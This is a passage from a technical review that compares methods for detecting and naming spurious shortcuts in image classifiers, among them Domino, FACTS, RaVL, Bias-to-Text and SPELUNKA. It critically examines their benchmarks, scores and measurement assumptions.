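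Four of the six methods tested in the study draw heat maps. TCAV, a concept-based method, measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user has chosen and illustrated with example images. The last method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. None of the six produces text, so the study does not directly show how well tools such as Domino name shortcuts, but it offers a way to measure both detection and false alarms.

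The researchers defined three measures, each of which compares two explanations:

- *Known signal detection*: the spurious model's explanation of an image with the cue, compared with an ideal explanation that marks only the cue. High similarity is good.
- *Cause for concern*: the spurious model's and the normal model's explanations of an image without the cue. High similarity is bad, because a user who never happens to look at an image with the cue would notice nothing odd.
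- *False alarm*: the two models' explanations of an image with the cue. High similarity is bad, because the normal model would look as guilty as the spurious one.

For heat maps, they used a standard score of visual similarity, the structural similarity index. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. On the hand X-rays, three of the heat-map methods got similar results, while Guided Backpropagation differed:

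| Measure | Tag, three methods | Tag, Guided Backpropagation | Blur, three methods | Blur, Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

The heat maps marked a visible tag fairly well but failed on the blur. They also tended to mark the tag even when the model ignored it. On the dog photographs, the researchers measured how closely the normal model's heat map resembled the ideal map of the tag. With the simplest method, the plain gradient, the similarity was 0.76, compared with 0.71 for the model that did rely on the tag, so a user could not have used these maps to tell the two models apart.

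The evidence about unknown cues is less clear. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that the heat maps give no warning if the user sees only images without the tag. But on their scale, scores of 0.35 to 0.39 mean weak similarity, so the two models' maps differed for three of the four methods. The difference may be unrelated to the tag, since two networks trained separately can produce different maps. Comparing two normal models would have helped settle this.

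TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts, and it was less prone to false alarms. It missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only medical concepts, such as particular finger joints, its scores did not distinguish the spurious model from the normal one. Similarly, the ranking of training images placed tagged images at the top only if the user started from a tagged test image.

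In the user study, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among those who had not heard about possible cues, the median rating for the spurious model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. A 3 is more cautious but hardly a rejection. With influential training images, the lower rating was not informative, because the normal model also got a 3. Among participants who knew about the cues, the median for the spurious model fell to 2 with TCAV but stayed at 3 with heat maps.

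A tool that correctly outputs "hospital tag" would tell an uninformed user which shortcut to look for. Given the ratings for heat maps, knowing this may not be enough, and the user would still need a good way to check whether the model relies on the tag.

### A dispute over the measures

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* objects that these measures are hard to interpret and that their units differ between kinds of explanation. When the researchers replaced heat maps with pure noise, the noise scored 0.965 on known signal detection, against 1.000 for a perfect heat map. This is a serious problem if it carries over to the original study, but it may not, because Adebayo and colleagues measured a similarity below 0.00023 between two images of random noise. The index depends on how pixel values are scaled, so the two teams probably scaled them differently.

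The proposed alternative is a larger version of the control-model test. For each cue, the researchers trained 100 models with the cue and 100 without it. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to tell which kind an explanation came from. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the other 60 models, so 0.5 means the explanations carry no usable information. On simple drawn shapes with a planted stripe, heat maps scored 0.831, influential training images 0.881 and extracted concepts 0.707.

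The explanations thus contained information about the shortcut, often in a form that people could not see. But the classifier had an advantage over any user, because it learned from 140 models whose status was known, all trained to test the same cue. The score shows that the explanations contain a trace of a familiar shortcut, and detecting that trace is much easier than finding a shortcut nobody has thought of.

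### Two weak substitutes

Exact matching rejects sensible answers, such as "couch" for "sofa". A person or a language model can instead judge whether a name is close enough, but some cases are hard to judge. Many judges would accept "man with glasses" for "glasses", although the word "man" could lead an engineer to investigate the wrong problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), a study of spurious correlations in models that answer questions about images, relied on two members of the research team for its human annotations. The researchers acknowledge that other annotators might decide differently, and that having people or language models judge free-form answers could introduce bias.

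Leniency also improves both scores at once, since each additional phrase a judge accepts can raise the discovery rate and removes an item from the list of false alarms. Control models offer some protection if the judge doesn't know which model a phrase came from, because leniency will then produce more matches for the control models too, and these are reflected in the net detection.

Another substitute is to retrain the model with the groups that a tool has found and see whether its worst-group accuracy improves. This has practical value, but accuracy can improve even if the tool names the shortcut wrongly or doesn't name it. Ravuru and Srivastava describe methods that infer groups from a model's errors, and one that uses clusters identified only by number. Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without any discovery step, just by training for longer.

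If debiasing with a tool's findings improves a model, that is some evidence that the tool has found something real. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, retraining with automatically discovered groups matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy of the same method with hand-labelled groups. The discovered groups were clearly useful, but the match doesn't establish that their descriptions were right. On sentiment classification, Ravuru and Srivastava found no feature that the model exploited, and debiasing with the features their tests had rejected did not help.

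If retraining brings no improvement, the result is harder to interpret. The tool may have misnamed the shortcut, or the retraining method may have failed. Plumb and colleagues also cite work in which fixing one blindspot often made a model worse on others, so a repair could lower the accuracy of the worst group even if the tool named the shortcut correctly.

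## Grouping the errors first and naming the groups afterwards

Domino first groups images on which a model fails in the same way, then looks for a phrase that fits each group. The phrase can only be as good as the group it describes, so most later tools of this kind are designed to improve the grouping, and several output no words at all.

### Domino's three steps

The first step turns every image into a vector. Eyuboglu and colleagues use CLIP for photographs. Chest X-rays and EEG recordings are very different from CLIP's training data, so for these they trained similar embeddings on scans and recordings paired with doctors' reports. The images under investigation need labels and predictions, but no captions.

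The second step fits a mixture model, a statistical model which assumes that the images come from several hidden groups. Each group j has a size, a region of the embedding space (a normal distribution), a distribution of true labels and a distribution of predictions. Write zᵢ for the vector of image i, yᵢ for its true label and ŷᵢ for the classifier's prediction. Domino looks for the groups that maximise

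ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

The fitting algorithm, expectation-maximisation, alternates between computing how likely each image is to belong to each group and re-estimating each group from the images that probably belong to it.

The weight γ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with the look of the image. At γ = 0, Domino would group images by appearance alone. A large γ is needed because the vectors are long, even after Domino has shortened them to 128 numbers. Suppose a misclassified image could go into either of two groups, one in which 90% of images have the same wrong prediction and one in which 10% do. With γ = 1, the prediction gives the first group an advantage of log 9, or about 2.2. This is cancelled if the image fits the second group better by only about 0.03 squared standard deviations per dimension. With γ = 10, which Eyuboglu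 and colleagues chose, the advantage is 22 and the difference in fit has to be ten times as large. They advise users to lower γ when the groups look incoherent and to raise it when the model does well on them.

Domino fits 25 groups and keeps those whose predictions differ most from their labels. This filter would miss a group with equal numbers of false positives and false negatives, because the share of positives would be the same in its predictions as in its labels. Domino therefore starts the fitting from groups that each contain almost entirely one combination of label and prediction, which helps separate different kinds of error.

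The third step chooses the words. For a phrase with vector t, Domino computes

score(t) = t · (average vector of the group − average vector of the class)

where the class is the most common one in the group. If the group consists of waterbirds on land, both averages reflect beaks and feathers, and the subtraction removes most of that. What remains is whatever distinguishes the group from other waterbirds, such as bamboo. Domino outputs the phrase with the highest score.

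The candidate phrases depend on the data. For ImageNet, they are "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words in the English Wikipedia. For CelebA, a language model filled the gaps in thirty templates, such as "a photo of a ... woman", and the researchers kept the 10,000 most probable of the 100,000 results. For X-rays, the candidates are 159,830 doctors' reports, so Domino returns reports that fit the group, and the reader has to find the relevant passage.

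### Domino's scores and the confusion matrix

Domino's 36% success rate at identifying slices compares with at most 23% for earlier methods. Its naming scores on photographs were similar for the three kinds of weakness:

| Weakness | Correct name ranked first | Correct name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Rare group | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Noisy labels | 39.0% | 48.7% |

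The method ranks the right word first out of about 10,000 in 41.0% of settings, which is impressive. But a longer list helps less with correlations than with rare groups. In 44.6% of the correlation settings, the correct phrase is not among the top ten.

Domino probably succeeded at both grouping and naming the same slice much less often. Eyuboglu and colleagues chose their illustrations from 45 correlation settings in photographs where the first five phrases included the slice's exact name and more than 80% of the group's top 25 images belonged to the slice. Their benchmark has 520 such settings with trained models. If these 45 are all that qualified among the 520, Domino did both in about 9% of them. This test is stricter than precision at 10, but closer to what an engineer needs, which is a correct phrase attached to images that illustrate it.

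Replacing CLIP with BiT, a network trained only on images, made the grouping worse for simulated models, lowering the mean precision at 10 by 9 points from 0.570. With trained models, the two did equally well. Both beat the classifier's own internal activations by nearly 15 points, but this gap was much smaller for planted correlations, presumably because a classifier that relies on a cue has to represent it somewhere. For trained models, then, CLIP's main benefit in Domino is that it makes the naming step possible.

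On correlation slices, the mixture model did worse than the baseline that only sorts images into the cells of the confusion matrix, by true label and prediction. For rare and mislabelled subclasses in photographs, the mixture model had a mean precision at 10 of 0.639, about twice that of the next-best method.

This can happen if, for example, 50 of 500 people without neckties wear glasses, and a model wrongly detects a necktie on half of those 50 and on 2% of the other 450. That gives 25 + 9 = 34 false positives, 74% of them with glasses, so ten images picked at random from this cell would have a precision of 0.74 on average. The mixture model can only improve on this by separating the 25 from the 9, but it may instead split the 25 into men and women, or add correctly classified photographs that look similar. With a rare subclass of 10 images and the same error rates, the cell would contain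 5 errors from the subclass and about 10 from elsewhere. Ten random images would then average only 0.34, leaving much more room for improvement by a method that uses image content.

Weak correlations also make high scores easier to get because the conflicting group is larger. At a correlation of 0.2, that group makes up 40% of a balanced dataset, so ten images chosen at random from the whole set would score 0.4 on average.

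Eyuboglu and colleagues suggest that looking at the confusion matrix may be enough when the correlation is strong. That may produce a good grouping score, but it would leave the engineer with 34 photographs and no indication that glasses are the cue. A high precision at 10 on a correlation slice is therefore weak evidence that a tool has isolated the cue, and the naming score is stronger evidence.

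### One direction per class

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, look for a single pattern that separates a class's errors from its successes, instead of fitting many groups. For each class, they train a linear classifier (a support vector machine) to predict from a held-out image's CLIP vector whether the original model classified that image correctly. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary in CLIP's space runs from images that the model tends to get right to images that it tends to get wrong. Later comparisons call the method Failure Directions.

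To describe a direction, the researchers take a reference caption r that fits the whole class, such as "a photo of a person", and candidate captions c that add a detail, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache". They embed both and compute

ĉ = (c − r) / ‖c − r‖

The subtraction isolates what the detail adds to the caption. It also removes most of the modality gap, since both vectors come from text. The captions whose ĉ lies furthest towards the error side describe the hard images. Domino chooses the phrase closest to the average of a group, whereas this method describes the boundary.

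Jain and colleagues tested the method on CelebA with a planted correlation between age and gender. The model had to tell old faces from young ones, and its training data overrepresented old men and young women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the images but 89% of those that the method flagged as likely errors. The method also captured these groups more consistently than Domino did. Given candidate captions that mentioned age, gender and facial features, it chose ones that identified gender as the difference.

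They measured naming more precisely on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 20 broad classes of five subclasses each. In every broad class they removed many training images of one subclass, such as beavers among the aquatic mammals. The method ranked the caption for that subclass first in 80% of the broad classes and in the top two in 95%. These figures are about twice Domino's, but the method chose among only five captions, so guessing would have achieved 20% and 40%. The test also concerns rare groups, not misleading cues planted in the images.

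The linear classifier's accuracy on held-out images also measures how systematic the errors are. If the classifier cannot predict errors on new images, the class has no clear failure pattern of this kind, and there is little reason to describe one. When Jain and colleagues strengthened the planted correlation in CelebA, this accuracy rose closely in line with it. The measure could prevent some false alarms, although errors may also be predictable for reasons other than a shortcut.

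Jain and colleagues' X-ray example shows how hard it can be to interpret a pattern without a known answer. The task was to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Some patients are too ill to stand, and radiographers often X-ray them from front to back instead of back to front. Such pictures made up 38% of the X-rays without effusion, 55% of those that the model got wrong and 60% of those that the method flagged. They were therefore only slightly more common in the flagged group than among all the errors. The model may be using the position as a sign of illness. It may also make more errors on these pictures because they are usually less clear. Jain and colleagues say only that the model might rely on position.

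The main limitation is that the method finds only one direction per class. If a model fails on old women and also on old people in hats, the method has to describe both failures with one boundary. Jain and colleagues leave separating multiple failures to future work.

### Four tools on the same models

Plumb and colleagues compared four tools that can return several groups. Barlow grows a decision tree on the features of a specially hardened network. Spotlight searches the embedding space for regions where the model's loss is high, without distinguishing false positives from false negatives. The other two are Domino and their own tool, PlaneSpot, which works as follows:

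1. Take all images of one class and extract the classifier's own internal representation of each.
2. Compress this representation to two dimensions with scvis, a program originally built to identify cell types.
3. Add the classifier's confidence in the correct class as a third coordinate, multiplied by a small weight.
4. Fit a mixture model to these points and let a standard statistical criterion choose the number of groups.
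5. Rank the groups by error rate multiplied by number of errors.

PlaneSpot found the most blindspots on all three of their benchmarks. These are SpotCheck's drawn shapes, photographs from COCO, and photographs from OpenImages in which the planted blindspots were kinds of bird:

| Tool | SpotCheck | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
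| Domino | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

PlaneSpot leads Domino by less than 0.05 on OpenImages, where both results have a standard error of 0.05. On COCO it leads by 0.10, with the same standard errors. Its lead is clear on SpotCheck, where it also had the lowest false discovery rate.

Scores fell sharply from drawn shapes to COCO, even though the researchers relaxed the thresholds there. On COCO, the best tool recovered fewer than half of the blindspots that the networks had verifiably learned. Photographs vary in far more ways than SpotCheck's shapes, and these networks probably had natural weaknesses that the tools also picked up. The OpenImages scores are higher, but the recall threshold was lower still, at 0.3, and a kind of bird is an easier target than "elephants with people".

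PlaneSpot, Spotlight and Barlow return sets of images without descriptions, and the comparison ignores the phrases that Domino can produce. The ranking therefore doesn't measure how often a user would learn the right word.

### What made blindspots hard to find

More blindspots per model lowered the tools' discovery rates and, on SpotCheck, also raised their false discovery rates. On COCO, Domino had a higher discovery rate than PlaneSpot when a model had one blindspot defined by a single object, but PlaneSpot did better when a model had several blindspots. A benchmark that plants one broad weakness per model would therefore favour Domino.

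All four tools had more trouble finding more specific blindspots on COCO, and all but Spotlight did on SpotCheck. All four also did worse when a blindspot depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture. The kind of feature that defined a blindspot affected Barlow and Domino, which represent images with a separate network, more than PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use the classifier's own representation.

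To see how much the representation matters, Plumb and colleagues gave Domino's clustering step the classifier's activations instead of CLIP vectors. Domino's discovery rate on SpotCheck rose from 0.64 to 0.80, and its false discovery rate fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Eyuboglu and colleagues, however, had found that activations did worse than CLIP on photographs. CLIP may be less useful for drawn shapes, or the classifier may represent SpotCheck's blindspots unusually well because it had to learn them as exceptions during training.

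When a tool missed a blindspot, the researchers checked what had happened to the images in it:

| Tool | In a group that mixes several blindspots | In a group with too many unrelated images | In a correct group, but too few to cover the blindspot | Not returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 39% | 44% | 15% | 2% |
| Spotlight | 33% | 4% | 46% | 13% |
| Domino | 36% | 24% | 38% | 0% |
| PlaneSpot | 57% | 42% | 0% | 0% |

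Merging was a major problem for every tool. Plumb and colleagues inspected PlaneSpot's two-dimensional maps for the ten models where it merged the most, and in eight of them they could easily see the blindspots as separate clusters. In those eight, the clustering algorithm merged blindspots that were separate on the map, so merging did not always happen because the classifier represented the blindspots similarly.

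Merging two blindspots into one group is particularly harmful if the group is then named, because its average may be close to neither blindspot. The reader sees a single phrase and has no reason to suspect two problems.

The tools' discovery rates also depended heavily on their settings. On the 20 models that the researchers used for tuning, Domino's rate was 0.48 with γ = 5, 0.72 with γ = 10 and 0.60 with γ = 20. PlaneSpot's was 0.95 with a confidence weight of 0.025 and 0.57 with a weight of zero, so it needs information about the model's errors, but very little. On a different set of 50 models, PlaneSpot's rate was 0.85 when it compressed to two dimensions and 0.53 when it compressed to 16.

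Spotlight found 88% of the blindspots whether its minimum group size was 1% or 2% of the data, but each setting did well on blindspots of a different specificity. A single setting may therefore be unable to find all of a model's blindspots. The SpotCheck scores also rely on tuning the tool with a list of the true blindspots, which someone examining a real model doesn't have.

### Making the shortcut stronger before looking for it

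Jain and colleagues use CLIP to avoid a problem that can arise when a tool uses the classifier's own representation. A network that fits its training data perfectly may have memorised the few old women in it. The network will then represent old women in the test set differently from those it trained on, so the two sets no longer form one group.

*FACTS*, by Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, instead makes memorisation harder by training a second network on the same data with a strong penalty on large weights, which restricts it to simple rules. If the background is easier to learn than the object, the restricted network will rely on the background and confidently misclassify the conflicting group.

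They try several penalties and choose the one for which the network's confidence in the correct label varies most within each class. A network that relies fully on a shortcut has high confidence in the correct label for images that follow the correlation and low confidence for the rest, so the variance is high. On one dataset where the cue matched the label in about 95% of cases, the restricted network's training accuracy was 23 points higher on images that followed the correlation than on conflicting ones. For an ordinary network the difference was 0.1 points, because it had memorised both kinds of image.

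The grouping step resembles Domino's, except that FACTS fits a separate mixture model for each class and uses the restricted network's scores for all classes rather than only the predicted label. As a result, two images of airplanes on water can end up in different groups if the network classifies one as a boat with 60% confidence and the other as a boat with 99% confidence.

Yenamandra and colleagues compared the tools on Waterbirds, on CelebA and on three versions of NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different contexts. Each version has six classes and six contexts, such as grass, water and dim lighting. Every context mostly appears with one class, in about 75%, 90% or 95% of cases, which leaves five conflicting groups per class. The scores are precision at 10:

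| Dataset | Failure Directions | Domino | FACTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CelebA | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| NICO++, 75% | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| NICO++, 90% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| NICO++, 95% | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.62 |

Waterbirds is too easy a test for this measure to distinguish between the tools. Half of the waterbirds in its test set stand on land, so ten chosen at random would score 0.5 on average. A program that sorted the pictures by background without using the classifier would score 1.0.

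NICO++ is a much harder test. Failure Directions has only one direction for five conflicting groups, so its low score is unsurprising. Domino can return many groups and still did little better. Yenamandra and colleagues then varied what the FACTS mixture model could use, again on the 95% version:

| Information used for grouping | Precision at 10 |
|---|---|
| Predicted label | 0.26 |
| CLIP vectors | 0.38 |
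| CLIP vectors and predicted label | 0.38 |
| Scores for all classes | 0.58 |
| CLIP vectors and scores for all classes | 0.62 |

CLIP vectors alone, fitted class by class, beat the full version of Domino, although they contain no information about the classifier's errors. Most of the remaining gain comes from the restricted network's scores, perhaps partly because each context in NICO++ belongs to one class. A bird on water should raise the score of whichever class usually appears on water, and a bird on rocks should raise a different one, so the pattern of scores almost identifies the context. A cue that doesn't point to one other class, such as a blur or a watermark spread over several classes, would show up less clearly in the scores.

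FACTS also returns 36 groups per class, and precision at 10 counts only the best match for each planted group. Yenamandra and colleagues therefore measured what share of the images in each conflicting group appeared in its best match. The average was 34% for FACTS and 15% for Domino. Even with FACTS, about two thirds of the relevant images fall outside the group a user would examine.

They named the groups using the captioning method of Kim and colleagues and showed examples for the class "bird", which the training data associate with grass. The method named the least accurate groups "bird: water" (21% accuracy) and "birds: sunset" (22%), and it named a group with 100% accuracy "birds: grass". These names are sensible, but they are illustrations and weren't scored. "Sunset" also isn't among the six planted contexts. The closest is "dim lighting", so an exact-match rule would mark "sunset"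 wrong.

Another drawback of FACTS is that an engineer who wants to know whether a particular model uses a shortcut still has to test that model separately. FACTS forms its groups using the restricted network and CLIP, not the model the engineer plans to deploy, so it would produce the same groups for a model trained in the ordinary way and for one trained with a method that removes its dependence on the background. This suits the researchers' stated aim of finding the parts of a dataset where a correlation fails, including parts that the model has memorised.

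### From whole images to regions

All of these tools give each image a single vector, which mixes the object with its surroundings. *RaVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) splits the images into regions and searches for the cue itself. It is designed for CLIP-style models that have been trained further on a smaller, specialised collection of images and texts. Such a model classifies a picture by finding the class name whose vector is closest to the picture's. If butterflies usually appeared with flowers in the extra training data, the model may place flowers close to the word "butterfly".

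RaVL embeds every region with the model under examination and clusters the results, so that one cluster might contain flowers and another wings. It then computes two numbers for each cluster. Among misclassified images that contain a region from the cluster, the *influence score* is the share in which that region is closer to the wrong answer than any other region in the image. RaVL computes this score for each true class whose accuracy is lower when the feature is present, takes the highest value and discards clusters below 0.25.

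The *performance gap* measures how much accuracy changes when the feature is present. For a class y,

gap(y) = w × (accuracy with the feature − accuracy without it)

w = 2 × (the smaller of the two groups) / (all images of the class)

Suppose that 20 of 100 beetle pictures contain flowers, and that the model gets 40% of these right and 90% of the others. Then w = 0.4 and the gap is 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.2. If 80 of 100 butterfly pictures contain flowers, and the model gets 95% of these right and 50% of the others, the gap is 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18. RaVL adds up the absolute values, which gives 0.38, and ranks the clusters by this total. The weight w keeps a feature that appears in only two pictures from ranking at the top just because the model happened to get both wrong.

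The benchmark contains 654 models with planted correlations. In some, a red rectangle accompanies one class of handwritten digits or clothing. In others, two kinds of object in COCO photographs go together. The scores below are precision at 10 in percent, first for all models and then for those whose correlation passed increasingly strict strength thresholds:

| Tool | All 654 models | Threshold 20 (369) | Threshold 30 (234) | Threshold 40 (168) |
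|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 21.2 | 18.2 | 15.5 | 12.5 |
| Failure Directions | 20.1 | 16.2 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Domino | 17.1 | 15.0 | 11.7 | 9.0 |
| RaVL | 61.8 | 76.2 | 84.2 | 91.1 |

Domino scored below random choice in every column. Varma and colleagues report that RaVL improved on the closest baseline by 191%. That baseline is random choice, since RaVL's 61.8 is 191% more than random choice's 21.2. On the strongest correlations, Spurious-Aware Detection scored 42.0, considerably better than chance, but RaVL scored more than twice as high.

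This benchmark scores tools on finding the cue, whereas Domino returns images on which the model fails, so its score doesn't show that it is worse than guessing at the task it was built for. Many of the images on which the model fails are butterflies without flowers. A tool that found this group perfectly would present ten images with no flower in them and score zero. That would also explain why Failure Directions fell from 20.1 to 1.5 as the correlations became stronger and the conflicting groups presumably easier to find. The same mismatch makes Bias-to-Text output "man" for a model that associates blond hair with women. Both benchmarks plant a correlation, but they count different answers as correct.

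RaVL's own average also needs some caution, because it includes the red rectangles, which are easy to isolate as a region. For one CLIP model on the 171 COCO settings alone, the score was 46.0, rising to 83.3 for the strongest correlations. Removing the influence score lowered the overall score from 46.0 to 40.9, and using an unweighted gap as the only criterion lowered it to 21.2. Most of the gain on photographs therefore came from ignoring features with too few examples. A method that cuts images into regions is also poorly suited to cues without a location, such as a blur over the whole picture.

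RaVL outputs a ranked list of unnamed clusters of image regions. A cluster of cropped flowers is much easier to interpret than a set of misclassified beetles, but someone still has to name it. Matching the regions to phrases in the same model's embedding would work poorly, because the model has learned to place flowers near "butterfly", so the phrase closest to the flowers could well be the class it wrongly predicts. The naming step would need an embedding that hasn't learned the same shortcut.

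## Starting from captions, keywords and language-model guesses

Domino, FACTS and RaVL first find groups of images or regions and describe them in words afterwards, if at all. Other tools start with words taken from captions, a user's list or a language model, then check which are associated with the classifier's errors or preferences. Their output is readable from the start, but it can include a word because a captioning program uses it often or a language model proposed it, even if the classifier doesn't depend on what the word describes.

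### Keywords from misclassified images

Bias-to-Text, the method of Kim and colleagues, handles one class at a time:

1. Collect the validation images of the class that the classifier gets wrong, and caption each with ClipCap, a fast captioning model.
2. Extract the words and short phrases that recur in these captions, using a standard keyword program.
3. Score each keyword by its average CLIP similarity to the misclassified images minus its average similarity to the correctly classified ones.
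4. Keep the keywords that score above 1.0.

The published scores go up to 3.61. A difference between two cosines can't exceed 2, so the researchers have presumably multiplied them by 100.

Kim and colleagues ran the tool on classifiers for Waterbirds and CelebA, where they already knew the cues. It output "forest" and "bamboo" for waterbirds, "beach" and "water" for landbirds, and "man" for blond people. They presented these as examples and did not measure recall, the share of planted shortcuts the tool would find.

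They also tried photographs with artificial corruptions. The tool output "snow" for added snow and "window" for added frost. The frosted pictures look like views through an icy pane. An exact-match rule would count "window" as a miss, although someone looking at the images could probably work out what was wrong.

To validate the score, the researchers ranked the waterbird images by their similarity to each keyword and measured how well this ranking separated the classifier's correct answers from its errors. This measure correlated with the keyword score at −0.95. But both numbers come from the same similarities and the same list of errors, so a strong correlation is close to guaranteed and is not independent evidence that the keyword describes a shortcut.

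A more informative comparison is between two classifiers, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained to minimise the error of the worst group:

| Class | Keyword | Ordinary training | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | man | 1.06 | not found |
| Waterbird | bamboo | 2.85 | not found |
| Waterbird | forest | 2.27 | 1.97 |
| Waterbird | woods | 2.24 | 1.88 |
| Landbird | seagull | 3.10 | 1.85 |
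| Landbird | beach | 2.45 | 1.15 |
| Landbird | water | 1.51 | 0.67 |

The second classifier depends much less on the background, yet the scores for "forest" and "woods" barely changed, and both words would still be on the list. The classifier may still use the background a little. But the scores would also stay high simply because they measure what the errors look like, not how many there are.

Suppose a class has 1,000 images on land and 1,000 on water, and a model misclassifies 300 of the land images and 30 of the water images. Land makes up 91% of the errors and 42% of the correct answers, a difference of 49 points. If better training cuts the errors to 30 and 3, land still makes up 91% of the errors but 49% of the correct answers, a difference of 42 points. The model makes a tenth as many errors, but the difference shrinks by only about a seventh. A keyword score is therefore hard to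 interpret without the error counts.

"Seagull" is the highest-scoring keyword for landbirds, although the class contains no seagulls. The captioner probably labelled a landbird as a seagull because it was on a beach, and the classifier makes the same mistake of identifying birds by their setting. The captioner's mistake is helpful here because "seagull" points towards the coast, but it also shows that a captioner's errors can depend on the cue under investigation.

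The cut-off of 1.0 is specific to CLIP, the model that computes the scores. Kim and colleagues repeated the scoring with other image-text models and got similar rankings but different values. "Player", for the blond class, scored 0.35 with CLIP and 1.30 with OpenCLIP. "Face" scored −0.28 with CLIP and 1.46 with BLIP-2, so with BLIP-2 and the same cut-off, the method would have reported a word that fits every photograph in CelebA.

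Some high-scoring keywords don't indicate a shortcut. Among ImageNet photographs labeled "fly", the keyword "bee" led the researchers to mislabeled pictures of bees. In Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from countries with different incomes, "cave" came up for wardrobes in dark rooms. The classifier might be relying on bright rooms to recognize wardrobes, or its training data might not have included wardrobes like these.

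### What happens when captions leave the cue out

A keyword can't appear in the output if the captioner never writes it. Kim and colleagues compared five captioners on nine keywords that at least one of them had produced. All five found the large planted cues, "man", "forest", "bamboo" and "beach", but they differed on the details. ClipCap missed "ocean" and "boat", and only ClipCap found "rainforest" and "lake". LLaVA, by far the slowest, found five of the nine keywords.

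Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, worked out what such omissions do to the result. Their tool examines image retrieval, in which a model like CLIP ranks pictures by how well they match a query such as "person". There are no right or wrong answers here, so there are no errors to describe. The tool compares the top-ranked pictures with the whole collection:

1. Caption every image in the collection.
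2. Have a language model extract the objects, descriptions and settings from each caption, and merge those that mean the same, such as "TV" and "television".
3. Rank the images by the query and take the top k.
4. For each of these entities, subtract its frequency in all captions from its frequency in the captions of the top k.
5. Resample the data 1,000 times, and report the entities whose 95% interval excludes zero. By default, the published results also require a shift of at least 5 percentage points.

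The captioner makes two kinds of mistake. Write α for the probability that it mentions an entity that is in the picture (its true-positive rate) and β for the probability that it mentions one that isn't (its false-positive rate). If a share p of the images really contains the entity, the expected share of captions that mention it is

αp + β(1 − p) = β + (α − β)p

The same formula holds for the top images, with their own share p_top. Subtracting one from the other removes the β that stands alone:

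observed shift = (α − β) × (p_top − p)

So the observed shift is the true shift multiplied by α − β. If a captioner has α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, and a cue is present in 50% of the top images and 20% of all images, the captions will mention the cue 45% and 24% of the time. The observed shift is then 0.21, while the true shift is 0.30. As long as α is larger than β, the captioner shrinks the shift but does not reverse it, which is why Parent and colleagues conclude that a biased captioner still gives the right direction.

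A shift can have the correct direction and still be too small to report. Suppose the captioner mentions a faint watermark in only 5% of the pictures that have one, and never invents one. The true shift of 0.30 becomes 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, well below the threshold of 0.05. Even a watermark that appeared in every top image and almost nowhere else would fall short, with a shift of just under 0.05.

Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this. With the same shares as before, 100 top images would contain 50 watermarks, and the captions would mention two or three of them. The captions of 100 images drawn from the whole collection would mention one, and chance could easily produce that difference.

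Parent and colleagues also give a bound on the sampling error. With probability 1 − δ, the observed shift lies within

ε = √( ½ × (1/k + 1/n) × log(4/δ) )

of its expected value, where n is the size of the collection. For 2,000 images and 95% confidence, ε is 0.33 with the top 20 images and 0.15 with the top 100. The direction is guaranteed only if the expected shift is larger than ε, and for a shift of 0.015 that would take nearly 10,000 top images. The bound is conservative and the resampling is more sensitive, but a cue that captions rarely mention needs far more data than these experiments used.

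The derivation also assumes that α and β are the same in the top images as in the whole collection. This may not hold, because top-ranked images may show things larger or more clearly. Suppose half of the images contain a cue, both at the top and overall, and the captioner mentions it in 60% of the top images that contain it but in only 40% of all images that contain it. The captions then show a shift of 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, and the tool reports an association that does not exist. β can also vary, since the captioner seems to write "seagull" more often when the background is a beach.

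### The greyscale and Waterbirds tests

Parent and colleagues tested the tool with an inserted cue. They turned a random half of a set of television photographs from Dollar Street grey, then ranked the whole set with CLIP by the query "expensive". None of the top 20 images was grey, which would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of happening if colour had no effect on the ranking. The tool reported "black-and-white" as the entity with the largest shift.

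This is a good test because the experimenters chose the grey images at random, so greyness could not stand in for cheaper televisions or poorer homes. They also removed the "black-and-white" direction from the query's vector, after which grey images appeared at the top about as often as in the whole collection. This is evidence that the ranking had depended on that direction. However, they added the cue to the images without training it into the model, so the tool detected CLIP's existing tendency to rank grey televisions low for "expensive". The test also covers only one cue, which affects the whole image, and almost any captioner will mention that a photograph is black and white.

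The Waterbirds test is much weaker. The tool extracted "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" from captions of the test images, and Parent and colleagues count this as recovering the known shortcut. They report how often these words occur in the captions, not how that frequency differs between top-ranked images and the rest. Half of the test images show water, so "water" would be common in the captions no matter which model was examined, and the result shows only that the captioner can recognize backgrounds.

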